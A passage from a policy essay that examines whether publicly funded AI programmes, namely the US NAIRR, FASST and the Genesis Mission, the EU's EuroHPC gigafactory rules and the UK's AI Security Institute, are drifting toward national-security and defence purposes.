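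Signs of this route would include the same machines appearing in a defence budget, or a condition in the funding law that requires the centre to serve a security purpose. New phrases in speeches would not be enough, since they might change only the justification.

### The agencies with the largest computers also have weapons missions

The US Energy Department runs some of the world's most powerful scientific supercomputers and also maintains the country's nuclear warheads. A legislature that wants public AI quickly will tend to give the job to an agency that already has buildings, power connections and experienced staff. The project's purpose can then change without anyone having planned it, because an agency with both missions can move people or machine time from one to the other by an internal decision, whereas a university would need a new contract or a new law.

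As an example of the combination, Sitaraman and Pascal describe FASST, a programme the Department of Energy proposed in 2024. It would use the department's data, staff and supercomputers for national security, science, energy and AI safety. The president's budget requested $455 million, which Sitaraman and Pascal doubted would pay for the security mission, "let alone a more expansive set of public interest missions". If money ran short and the security mission was funded first, civic users would get whatever was left.

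The 2027 budget request has since proposed $1.2 billion for running and upgrading supercomputers at the same department's Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). This is not evidence of drift, because both laboratories do a great deal of open science. Lockwood would add that the department has served researchers well for decades while keeping its weapons mission.

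An investigator would therefore have to look inside the agency for signs of drift, such as a rising share of computing time for classified work or the transfer of a computer from the office that funds science to the one that maintains weapons.

### Security customers set the requirements

A large customer can change a product without owning the organisation that makes it. A defence department might ask for a version that runs on an isolated network, priority when machines are busy, or the removal of limits on use. If the department pays for most of the work, the developers will probably build what it wants first and adapt that version for everyone else.

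Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld something from the government over a political disagreement. A dispute in early 2026 came close to being an example. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models for government and classified work, but refused to let customers use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected. The Cairo Review describes the question as whether the developer or the military customer decides the limits, and predicts that the state will become less flexible as a model becomes indispensable.

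The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned federal agencies from using its products, although the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, according to CEPA's *Setting AI Rules of Engagement*. Anthropic had private customers and could survive without the Pentagon. A public laboratory that got its whole budget from the government would find it much harder to refuse the government's demands.

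Safety standards can change in the same way. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and safety organisations now use talk of an arms race to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that engineers should measure a danger and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones. A public model might then reach hospitals after passing tests that a defence customer chose for its own purposes.

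The clearest evidence would be in contracts: who writes the acceptance tests, who can veto a use, and whose jobs run first.

### Matching the frontier becomes the measure of success

Even the civic proposals contain a version of this pressure. Tan and colleagues want everyone to be able to build on and use "competitive models", but a model that is competitive this year may not be next year.

Suppose a public laboratory has 100 units of computing in its first year and needs 20 of them to match the best private model. Suppose also that the amount needed to match the frontier triples every year, while the laboratory's supply grows by half. (These rates are invented.) In the second year it needs 60 of its 150 units, and in the third 180 of 225. The share used for a single model has risen from 20 to 80 per cent, which leaves only a fifth for outside users. In the fourth year the laboratory would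 need 540 units and have about 338.

At that point its director can either stop trying to match the frontier or look for a richer sponsor. Security agencies are obvious candidates, because a small lead over a rival may matter more to them than to a hospital or a university.

Schneier and Sanders give a reason to accept a lag behind the frontier, noting that frontier models lose their value within months and that open-source and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind. A public laboratory could adapt those free models and use the rest of its computing time to serve users. That would be enough for Sitaraman and Pascal's arguments about veterans' benefits and hunger, but not for their argument about high-risk AI, which requires the government to be at the cutting edge.

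The laboratory's annual reports would show which choice it had made. Its measure of success has changed if it stops reporting how many users it served and starts comparing its test scores with those of the best private or foreign model, while one training run takes most of its chips.

### A crisis brings secrecy and emergency powers

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts a sudden change of this kind. He notes that officials dismissed Covid in early March 2020, yet within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of national income. He expects a frightening demonstration of AI, such as autonomous hacking of critical systems, to have a similar effect.

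A milder version happened in 2026. The Trump administration strongly favoured rapid innovation until Anthropic announced Mythos. Someone from the national security world laughed and told Rinehart, "No one cared about AI until Mythos" (Rinehart, 2026, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*).

In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that less than two weeks later it cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's new model and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest one publicly. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, AI labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the process, because nobody had settled who had the authority to decide.

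Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect future crises to favour intelligence agencies and the military if civilian agencies lack the staff to respond. Security agencies know their own fields, but they tend towards secrecy and central control. They might, for instance, test a dangerous open-weight model in secret and persuade political leaders that a ban was the only answer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, raises a similar worry that the question of who may use frontier models is moving from open politics into national security.

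The US government can use its legal powers over industry in peacetime. Congress passed the Defense Production Act to mobilise industry for war, but presidents of both parties have since used it to subsidise favoured industries. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) blames an ever-expanding definition of national defence. In 2023 the Biden administration used the act to require developers of powerful AI models to share safety-test results.

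Emergencies also change how people argue. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how a security framing can turn a policy choice with several reasonable answers into a yes-or-no question about national survival. A board that would normally weigh its users' needs against a risk then has little to discuss. Restricting access also does not always make people safer. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that restrictions concentrate power over AI in a few companies, while governments and industry spend too little on making ordinary systems harder to attack.

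The 2026 restrictions applied to private companies, created no state laboratory and ended within weeks. A crisis can therefore pass without lasting change. At a public AI centre, observers would need to check whether the emergency order has an end date, who can renew it, and whether the centre readmits its users and resumes publishing its records afterwards.

### Is securitisation inevitable?

These routes would matter less if every important AI project were bound to come under national-security control anyway. In early 2025, Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* against treating that outcome as certain. He used "securitisation" to mean any shift of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial circles to the national security world.

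Leicht found little sign of it at the time. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, and it did not seem to be hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked mostly about civilian benefits and risks. China's government also seemed to treat its AI labs more like car makers than arms manufacturers.

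He thought there were good reasons for this. Private investors were already paying for progress, and competition among American companies was keeping the country ahead. Taking control would be expensive and anger the president's supporters in the technology industry, who wanted the government to spend less and leave them alone. Computers, phones and the internet had become strategically important while remaining mostly in private hands.

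Leicht suggested that some of the many people who predicted the opposite would gain from being right. Start-ups would find it harder to challenge a leading lab with close government ties. Defence contractors would win business, and safety advocates might persuade Republicans to regulate AI as a strategic weapon when they would not regulate it as a commercial product. Once enough prominent people predict securitisation, others rewrite their proposals to suit it, and money and policy follow.

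Leicht does not discuss Sitaraman and Pascal, but their paper shows how securitisation could reach public AI. They took a proposal that others had defended on civic grounds and addressed it to people who worry about China. They may have been entirely sincere, since Pascal spent more than a decade as a national security and domestic policymaker. Even so, legislators who hear the argument learn to judge public AI by what it does for security. Leicht's warning matters most if he is also right that securitisation is hard to reverse, because classified information, defence contracts and Pentagon budget lines tend to last.

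*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that AGI would give governments a stronger incentive to get involved than almost any earlier technology did. Governments exist largely to protect national security, and they took an interest in nuclear weapons, missiles and cryptography once they understood how important these were. Control could start informally, without a new law or the purchase of a company. A couple of officials might visit each lab and ask to follow its progress, hoping that nothing more formal would be necessary.

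The weakest part of this case is the claim that existing law is adequate. It is based largely on answers from two chatbots, and the essay states that its writer has no expertise in law or government. The historical examples are also mixed. According to the essay, the US government slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a lot and of missiles somewhat, but failed to control cryptography, which like AI consists mostly of software and ideas. Even if a government is almost certain to seek control of AGI, it might fail, or it might gain control without building AGI itself.

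*Soft Nationalization*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, offers a more plausible middle position. It lists thirteen sets of tools the US government could use to gain influence over AI labs, from milder ones such as reporting rules and resident inspectors to stronger ones such as board seats and a licence for each large training run. It predicts that officials will use more of these tools as their security worries grow, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. Buying companies worth trillions of dollars would be hard, and officials could get most of what they wanted without owning them.

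Events since then have favoured this view over both of the stronger ones. By mid-2026, The Cairo Review described soft nationalisation as already under way and formal nationalisation as still distant. It suggested four developments that could increase the government's involvement: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, or a Chinese breakthrough.

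Leicht seems to have underestimated the appetite for state involvement. By November 2026 the US government held stakes in 40 companies. Klaassen, in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026), sees these stakes as bids for control, unlike past rescues of failing firms. But the opposition Leicht hoped for also exists. In June, Adam Thierer made the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Leicht had also allowed that an outside shock could overcome the barriers he described, and Mythos was such a shock.

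Security talk leads to different policies in different places. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examines 25 American statements about AI from government agencies, technical organisations and the media, and finds two patterns: some speakers dwell on enemies, which helps to justify extraordinary measures, while others dwell on risks and recommend prevention through ordinary regulation. Sitaraman and Pascal use both patterns, writing about competition with China and about the dangers of the technology itself. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that they use the same words about safety and risk but regulate quite different things.

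Almost all of this evidence concerns private labs, and most of Leicht's barriers come from private ownership, which public labs lack. A government that wants to redirect a public lab has no shareholders to compensate or venture investors to scare off, and it has often already paid for the chips. For now, such a lab is protected mainly because its models are too weak for a security agency to want them. That protection would shrink as the lab caught up with the frontier, unless its founders had made its purpose and its users' rights hard to change.

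## Has public AI in the United States moved toward national security?

Three federal programmes show how far public AI in the United States has moved toward national security. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. In 2024, the Energy Department proposed FASST, a much larger effort with both scientific and security aims. The department's current programme, the Genesis Mission, began in November 2025.

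### A security commission backed the civilian programme

NAIRR is the closest of the three to public AI, yet one of its first official backers was a national-security body. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for 2019 and asked it how AI could serve "the national security and defense needs of the United States", according to NSCAI's *Final Report*. In early 2020 NSCAI recommended a NAIRR pilot and a doubling of federal funding for non-defence AI research.

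NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) argued that NAIRR was needed because large technology companies and elite universities had the computers for advanced AI research, and most other universities did not. The commissioners expected this "compute divide" to weaken university research and hold back small businesses. They wanted NAIRR to start with $30 million a year in federal money plus contributions from companies. It would use private technology and existing government facilities to avoid the high cost of starting a government data centre. The federal contribution was small compared with the $32 billion a year they wanted spent on non-defence AI research by 2026.

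They justified this by the need for American leadership, and cited the money Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. But they had researchers and students in mind as users. Similarly, Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of a defence bill, but gave the planning of NAIRR to NSF, a civilian agency, working with the White House science office.

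The planners then added a civic argument. The NAIRR Task Force's interim report (2022) included protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties in its objective. In its final report (2023), the task force argued that unequal access narrowed the range of people and ideas in AI and contributed to bias in AI systems. The task force's twelve experts came equally from government, universities and private organisations. One worked at Google Cloud and another at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. They asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023).

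### NAIRR runs on borrowed machines

Congress has never funded NAIRR on that scale. Following an executive order by President Biden, NSF began a pilot in January 2024 using existing public supercomputers and resources lent by companies and other agencies.

Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, mostly time on its own cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in computing credits, according to NSF. Some smaller gifts were for specific kinds of research. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society, and Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change.

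NAIRR is a weak counterweight to AI companies. It can help a university team study a company's model, but the company decides how much access to donate and sometimes what the access is for. For example, a researcher checking OpenAI's safety claims may have to use credits that OpenAI donated.

The pilot has nevertheless grown. It reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*), compared with just over 400 in its first 18 months. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner.

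Under the terms in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the centre may not use the award to buy or run the computers that researchers need, or to do research itself. It will run a web portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the resources. It will also set up a forum in which users elect a chair and a board. The award is $7 million a year, compared with more than $400 million a year for the task force's plan, which also covered computing.

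NSF is spending more on related projects. In August it started a $100 million programme of regional AI hubs, beginning with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). NSF has also committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to fully open scientific models from the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit that develops OLMo.

NAIRR's legal position is less secure than its operations because no law establishes it. Until Congress passes one, a future administration could close NAIRR or change its purpose without a vote. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law. Senators from both parties have also introduced a version, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*.

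The Trump administration has so far kept this Biden-era programme but defends it differently. It recommended the operations centre in an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. NSF's current goals for NAIRR are faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, wider use of public and private resources, and AI that is interpretable, secure and trustworthy. The stated goals no longer include civil rights or unequal access. In July 2026 NSF joined the Genesis Mission, and Ashley Atkins, the operations centre's deputy director, has described the centre as specifically aligned with the mission.

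The Defense Department's role in NAIRR and the NAIRR Secure branch are less military than they sound. The department and its research agency, DARPA, are partners that contribute expertise and software, and NSF's list of contributions shows no machine time reserved for them. NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department, exists to let researchers work with confidential data, such as medical records, without exposing it.

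### FASST asked for much more

FASST, which Sitaraman and Pascal cited as an example of combining security with public-interest research, is short for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology. Its roadmap had four parts, as MeriTalk reported:

- scientific data in a form that AI systems can learn from
- computers and platforms on the scale that frontier AI requires
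- AI models and systems that are safe, secure and trustworthy
- applications of those models

Officials used civic and security language side by side. The Department of Energy (2024) promised to "harness AI for the public good" and said in the same announcement that it wanted its scientific AI systems to be the most powerful in the world, partly for national security. When it asked for public comments that autumn, it described the goal as "a national AI capability for the public interest".

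Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, called the $455 million in the president's budget request a starting point and said FASST would arguably need tens of billions over five years (Axios, *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, 2024). A bipartisan Senate bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion, according to Utility Dive. The department could not go ahead on this scale without Congress (Dabbs, *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*, 2024).

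Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025, and FASST never became a funded programme under that name. Ten months into Donald Trump's second term, the same department began a programme with the same laboratories and much the same subjects.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed the founding order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 24 November 2025. In its opening section, he wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compared the effort needed to the Manhattan Project.

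The work the president ordered is mostly scientific. The Energy Department is to use the government's scientific datasets to train foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) and to create AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. The stated purposes include faster scientific breakthroughs, stronger national security and American technological dominance, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *President Launches Genesis Mission for AI Innovation*. The president's science adviser leads the mission, and the energy secretary implements it.

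The University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025) describes the planned system as a "closed-loop" platform for experiments. In such a loop, a model might suggest a new battery material, a robotic laboratory would make and test it, and the results would go back to the model to improve its next suggestion. The Department of Energy aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to its *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

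The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons under the department's National Nuclear Security Administration. The other 14 mainly do civilian research. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are taking part in the first Genesis projects, so at least two of the weapons laboratories are included.

The Department of Energy chose the first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear power facilities faster and run them more cheaply. The department counts weapons and science laboratories together, so its figures do not show how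 many projects the weapons laboratories lead.

Winning teams get access to the Genesis platform, which includes the department's supercomputers, software for running AI agents, and models from private companies. Access is narrower than for NAIRR, which serves students and teachers as well as researchers, because teams enter Genesis by winning a competition to work on problems the government has chosen.

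In October the Department of Energy announced twelve larger awards worth $159 million and counted 297 projects in the first year. They include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures to help engineer hardier crops, and better ways to extract rare-earth elements, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, will design chips that can survive in space and under high radiation. These chips would also be useful to the military, but Fermilab needs them for physics.

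On the same day, the White House announced that eleven companies had promised the Genesis consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and that Anthropic and Google also contributed. The total is about eight times the $293 million the department offered in its main call for projects. The department required large teams to have an industry partner, and the first 278 projects include more companies (157) than universities.

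Pledged credits are worth less to a laboratory than the same amount in cash, because the companies set the price of their own services and a team cannot spend Nvidia's credits on a chemist's salary. Even so, the pledges show how heavily Genesis relies on the private AI industry.

### Is Genesis trying to build AGI?

Genesis is not a government attempt to reach AGI before private companies do. It mainly uses those companies' models, and it also builds specialised models for science. A government trying to reach AGI first would not divide its money among nearly 300 projects on subjects such as enzymes and geothermal reservoirs. The October awards average about $13 million each, while the xAI cluster described earlier cost an estimated several billion dollars.

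The department's vocabulary could mislead people about this. In July it described its projects as using AI. In October it called the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)" and promised, for example, "foundational SI tools to predict and design functional enzymes". These projects apply AI to particular scientific problems, and several still have "AI" in their titles. None is an attempt at superintelligence in the usual sense. The new label probably comes from an executive order on "super intelligence" that the White House unveiled at the end of September.

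By the definition used here, Genesis is not a state frontier project, because the government directs it but is not trying to build the most capable AI. It could become one more easily than NAIRR could. The founding order already describes a race, the department is buying more supercomputers, and some of its laboratories have experience with classified work. The president could also rewrite the order without a vote in Congress, but he would still need far more money and probably the cooperation of the companies whose models Genesis now uses.

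Classified projects at the weapons laboratories might differ from the public ones. But an attempt to build AGI would be hard to hide completely, because it would need huge amounts of electricity and thousands of advanced chips.

### Open models as a security policy

Security arguments do not always lead to secrecy. In August 2026, the Energy Department began an initiative to develop open-weight models for science. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint effort with the AI company Arcee, according to *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026). Researchers and companies can offer to help with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, or fine-tuning, which adapts it to particular tasks. The department plans to invite new contributions about every three months.

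Genesis-Science-1 will be closer to public AI than most of Genesis's work if anyone can download the finished model. Users would still need their own chips to run it, and the department rather than the public would decide its purpose.

Three months later, the chairmen of two House committees, Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for American open models on security grounds. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and had taken evidence from companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies chose the Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and almost as good as the best American ones. No American open-weight model could compete at that price and performance.

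The chairmen worry most about dependence on the models. They compare them to telephone network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. A model could be harder to remove, because developers can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. The chairmen's first group of recommendations is therefore headed "Build the American Alternative".

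They also worry about hacking, a concern that applies to open models in general. They report that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu can write complete cyberattacks about as well as an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Because Zhipu published the weights, anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip out the safeguards. An equally capable American open-weight model would have the same weakness, and Chinese hackers could download it too.

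Replacing Chinese models does not require public ownership either, because a cheap open model from an American company would address the chairmen's concern about dependence just as well. Genesis-Science-1 would not be an obvious replacement, since it is for scientific research and companies such as DoorDash need inexpensive models for everyday business.

A security argument can win support for openness, but the support may not last. Vincent and colleagues want public models because people should be able to use and govern them, and this reason would still hold if China stopped releasing models. The chairmen's reason would become much weaker. If an American open model ever gave China a military advantage, the same concern for security would be a reason to withdraw it.

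### Applying the seven-part test

The table gives the position of NAIRR and Genesis in late 2026 on the seven questions used for the invented Lakeside centre.

| Question | NAIRR | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purpose | AI research and training; no statute of its own as of mid-2026 | Science, national security and technological dominance, under an executive order |
| Controlling agency | NSF | Energy Department, with the president's science adviser leading |
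| Users | Researchers, teachers and students | National laboratories and teams that win awards |
| Openness | Favours open research; controls access to sensitive data | Plans an open-weight model; weapons laboratories also take part |
| Capability sought | Computing and models good enough for users' projects | AI that speeds up research on chosen problems |
| Measure of success | Projects and students supported | Twice the scientific productivity within a decade |
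| Power to stop | NSF, which reviews the operations centre after two years; Congress, through its budget | The president, by revoking the order; Congress, through its budget |

NAIRR's purpose has not changed. A civilian agency still runs it for researchers and students, and the number of users has grown. Officials justifying it now talk somewhat more about American leadership and less about fairness, but this is partly a return to the reasoning of 2021, when NSCAI, a national-security commission, argued that wider access would help keep the country ahead. NAIRR's history is closer to the reverse of mission drift, because that commission helped create a civilian institution.

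NAIRR's link with Genesis could change who can use it. NSF has not said that Genesis will determine who gets computing time, but if applicants had to show that their work served a Genesis priority, a historian or a linguist might no longer qualify.

Genesis has not drifted from its own purpose either, because national security was part of it from the start. FASST is a better starting point for comparison. Both programmes combine science, energy and national security and rely on the same laboratories, so they differ mostly in how they are justified. Biden's officials spoke of "the public good", while the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) uses the phrase "energy dominance". The programmes also differ in substance, since safe and trustworthy AI was one of FASST's four parts but does not appear in the department's short description of Genesis.

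### The dispute over research money

It is harder to rule out that money has been diverted from civic programmes to security ones. The office of Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and the director of Genesis, is reportedly diverting research funds to the mission. Gil disputed these reports in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

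The budget figures show why scientists are worried. The newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* reports that the administration requested $7.3 billion for the department's Office of Science for 2027, 13 per cent less than the year before. The cut of about $1.1 billion is close to the $1.2 billion that the same request included for supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. This does not prove that the cut would pay for the supercomputers, and Congress may reject it, as it did most of the cuts requested for 2026.

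It is also hard to tell how much of the money for Genesis is new. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) says that the department's first large investment in Genesis, of more than $320 million, drew on Trump's 2025 tax law and on other money that Congress had given the department. Some of that money may have gone to AI research anyway, under a different name. In that case, the total would overstate both the size of Genesis and the amount that other research lost.

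Even if Gil's critics are right, most of the known projects are civilian. A physicist who lost a grant to a Genesis project on enzymes could fairly complain, but the money would still be funding science. To show that money was diverted to national security, the critics would need evidence that it went to weapons work.

Genesis also cannot be the reason NAIRR began with so little money. The task force asked for $2.6 billion in early 2023, almost three years before Genesis existed, and Congress did not provide it then.

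Genesis may be a more serious competitor for NAIRR's private donations. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google support both programmes, but Nvidia has pledged more than 30 times as much to Genesis as to the NAIRR pilot, and OpenAI about 160 times as much. Even without Genesis, these companies might not have given NAIRR more. If they stopped supporting NAIRR, public supercomputers could keep much of it running, but its researchers would lose donated access to frontier models, which only the companies can supply.

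## Have other countries kept public AI civilian?

Some governments have kept public AI civilian so far. The European Union had the clearest civilian rule, but it has opened much of its programme to defence. None of the programmes below aims to be the first to build AGI, so a move toward defence is not in itself a move toward a state frontier project.

### Four ways for a government to get AI

In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) compare nine governments' programmes and find four approaches. Their definition of public AI is looser than Vincent and colleagues' because it includes any government effort to build a layer of the AI stack, even if the public cannot use the result.

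| Approach | How the government gets AI | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Companies supply it under contract | India | The state depends on suppliers and learns little itself |
| Networked collaboration | Universities, research institutes and nonprofits build it with public money | Canada | Rivalling companies takes huge scale and steady funding |
| State-corporate fusion | The state invests in companies and steers them | United Arab Emirates | Outsiders cannot easily tell public benefit from private gain |
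| Public option | The government builds and runs it | Japan | The state must keep paying for staff and machines |

India's programme, IndiaAI, offers researchers and businesses more than 18,000 graphics processors from ten companies. The companies still own the chips and rent them out at a discount for an initial three years. The government gives work to the cheapest bidders first, and critics expect this to reward firms that supply old chips. IndiaAI also plans public language models for Indian languages that companies may neglect. Sitaraman and Parek are unsure how public all this will be, because the firms of Mukesh Ambani and Gautam Adani, two of India's most powerful businessmen, are leading the building of data centres.

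In the United Arab Emirates, members of the royal families invest in AI companies and also head government agencies that can guide AI rules. The country also has a public option, a publicly owned language model called Falcon that serves Arabic speakers. In May 2025, Sitaraman and Parek thought it was too early to know whether publicly built models could compete with private ones.

Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure is a public computing system that researchers and companies can use for AI projects. It is small by the standards of private industry. The Japanese government wanted to stay competitive in technology and to rely less on American firms.

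All four approaches could serve civilian or military ends, but some could be switched more easily than others. India's government would have to renegotiate with the companies that own the chips, while Japan's could reassign time on its own machine. In the Emirates, an investor who also heads an agency could redirect a project and leave little public record. A public option gives the state the most direct control. Supporters of public AI usually count this as an advantage, but a later government could use the same control to turn the machines over to defence.

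### The European Union's civilian rule

EU countries buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, national governments and industry associations. Its current rules began with the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). Under Article 16, the supercomputers are open to public and private users, and use of them "shall focus on civilian applications". Public researchers pay nothing for their share of the EU's computing time, experts review most requests, and most users must share what they learn.

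Even in 2021, this rule did not exclude defence. Article 17 lets the EU claim direct access to the machines for emergencies, or for cases it "considers essential for its security and defence", and EuroHPC's director must grant the request. Ministers capped commercial services at 20 per cent of the EU's machine time but set no such cap for defence in Article 17, and they left the detailed conditions to EuroHPC's governing board.

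The wording began to change in late 2025, when the Council was amending the regulation to allow AI gigafactories. These are data centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with 25,000 at the largest of EuroHPC's earlier "AI factories". The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a draft from 28 November, dropped the words about civilian applications from Article 16. It still reserved most use of the machines for publicly funded research, public-sector work and innovation by small companies. But a defence ministry is part of the public sector, and under the draft, anyone who objected to its use of the machines could no longer cite the words about civilian applications.

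A draft is weaker evidence than a law, but lawmakers openly stated the same aim in a law three weeks later. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) amended five funding laws to encourage investment in defence. According to its preamble, gigafactories should become "key infrastructure" for the rapid expansion of AI in defence technologies, and the defence industry is among the sectors that the factories and gigafactories should help to compete.

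The binding articles changed as well as the preamble, which explains the law's aims but does not entitle anyone to computing time. The Digital Europe Programme, which provides up to €2.1 billion of the €4.1 billion that the EU contributes to EuroHPC, must now support dual-use projects. Lawmakers also added defence to the programme's list of areas of public interest, alongside health, education and transport.

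Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme and EuroHPC's second-largest source of EU money, changed less. Its research must still focus exclusively on civil applications, except under one scheme that funds small companies. In June 2026, the agency that runs the scheme opened a €100 million fund for defence start-ups, a first for Horizon Europe according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence technologies*. The exception applies only to the current long-term EU budget, so it will have to be agreed again to continue under the next one.

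The gigafactory rules became law in January 2026 as the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). EuroHPC's governing board must now write access rules for projects "related to security", a phrase that could cover anything from protecting hospital networks to planning military operations. A gigafactory's operators need advance approval to change its strategic purpose significantly. That approval comes from a body representing the European Commission and the governments that funded the gigafactory. In the November draft, ministers explained that the approval was meant to keep gigafactories aligned with the "public interest objectives" behind the public money. The adopted article omits this explanation, though lawyers may simply have cut it as a drafting edit.

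Public control also covers only part of each gigafactory. The EU pays for up to 17 per cent of the computing equipment, national governments must at least match that, and a consortium that may include private companies pays the rest. Machine time is divided in proportion to funding, so if the EU and the host country each pay 17 per cent, together they get 34 per cent of the time and the consortium gets the other 66 per cent. The article on gigafactories does not restrict the consortium's share to civilian customers. Operators must send the governing board a yearly audit of how users spent the EU's time. The audit would show whether security projects were taking a growing share of that time, but not what the consortium had sold to arms manufacturers.

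The EU's public computing is therefore not limited to civilian use, and the rule changes of 2025 and 2026 opened it further to defence. On the seven-part test, the legal purpose has changed and the list of possible users has grown. EuroHPC is still in charge, and the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* still lists researchers, start-ups, industry and public authorities as the users of gigafactories. How far practice has changed depends on who gets the computing time.

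The main reason lawmakers gave in December 2025 was Russia's war against Ukraine. The EU's case is evidence that a nearby war can shift public AI toward defence even when nobody involved is trying to build AGI.

### The United Kingdom's institute, supercomputers and Sovereign AI unit

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to eWeek, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks" of AI, including social harms. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference in Munich that it would become the AI Security Institute.

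The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, changed the institute's work as well as its name. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the interior ministry on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory to assess the risks of the most advanced models, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

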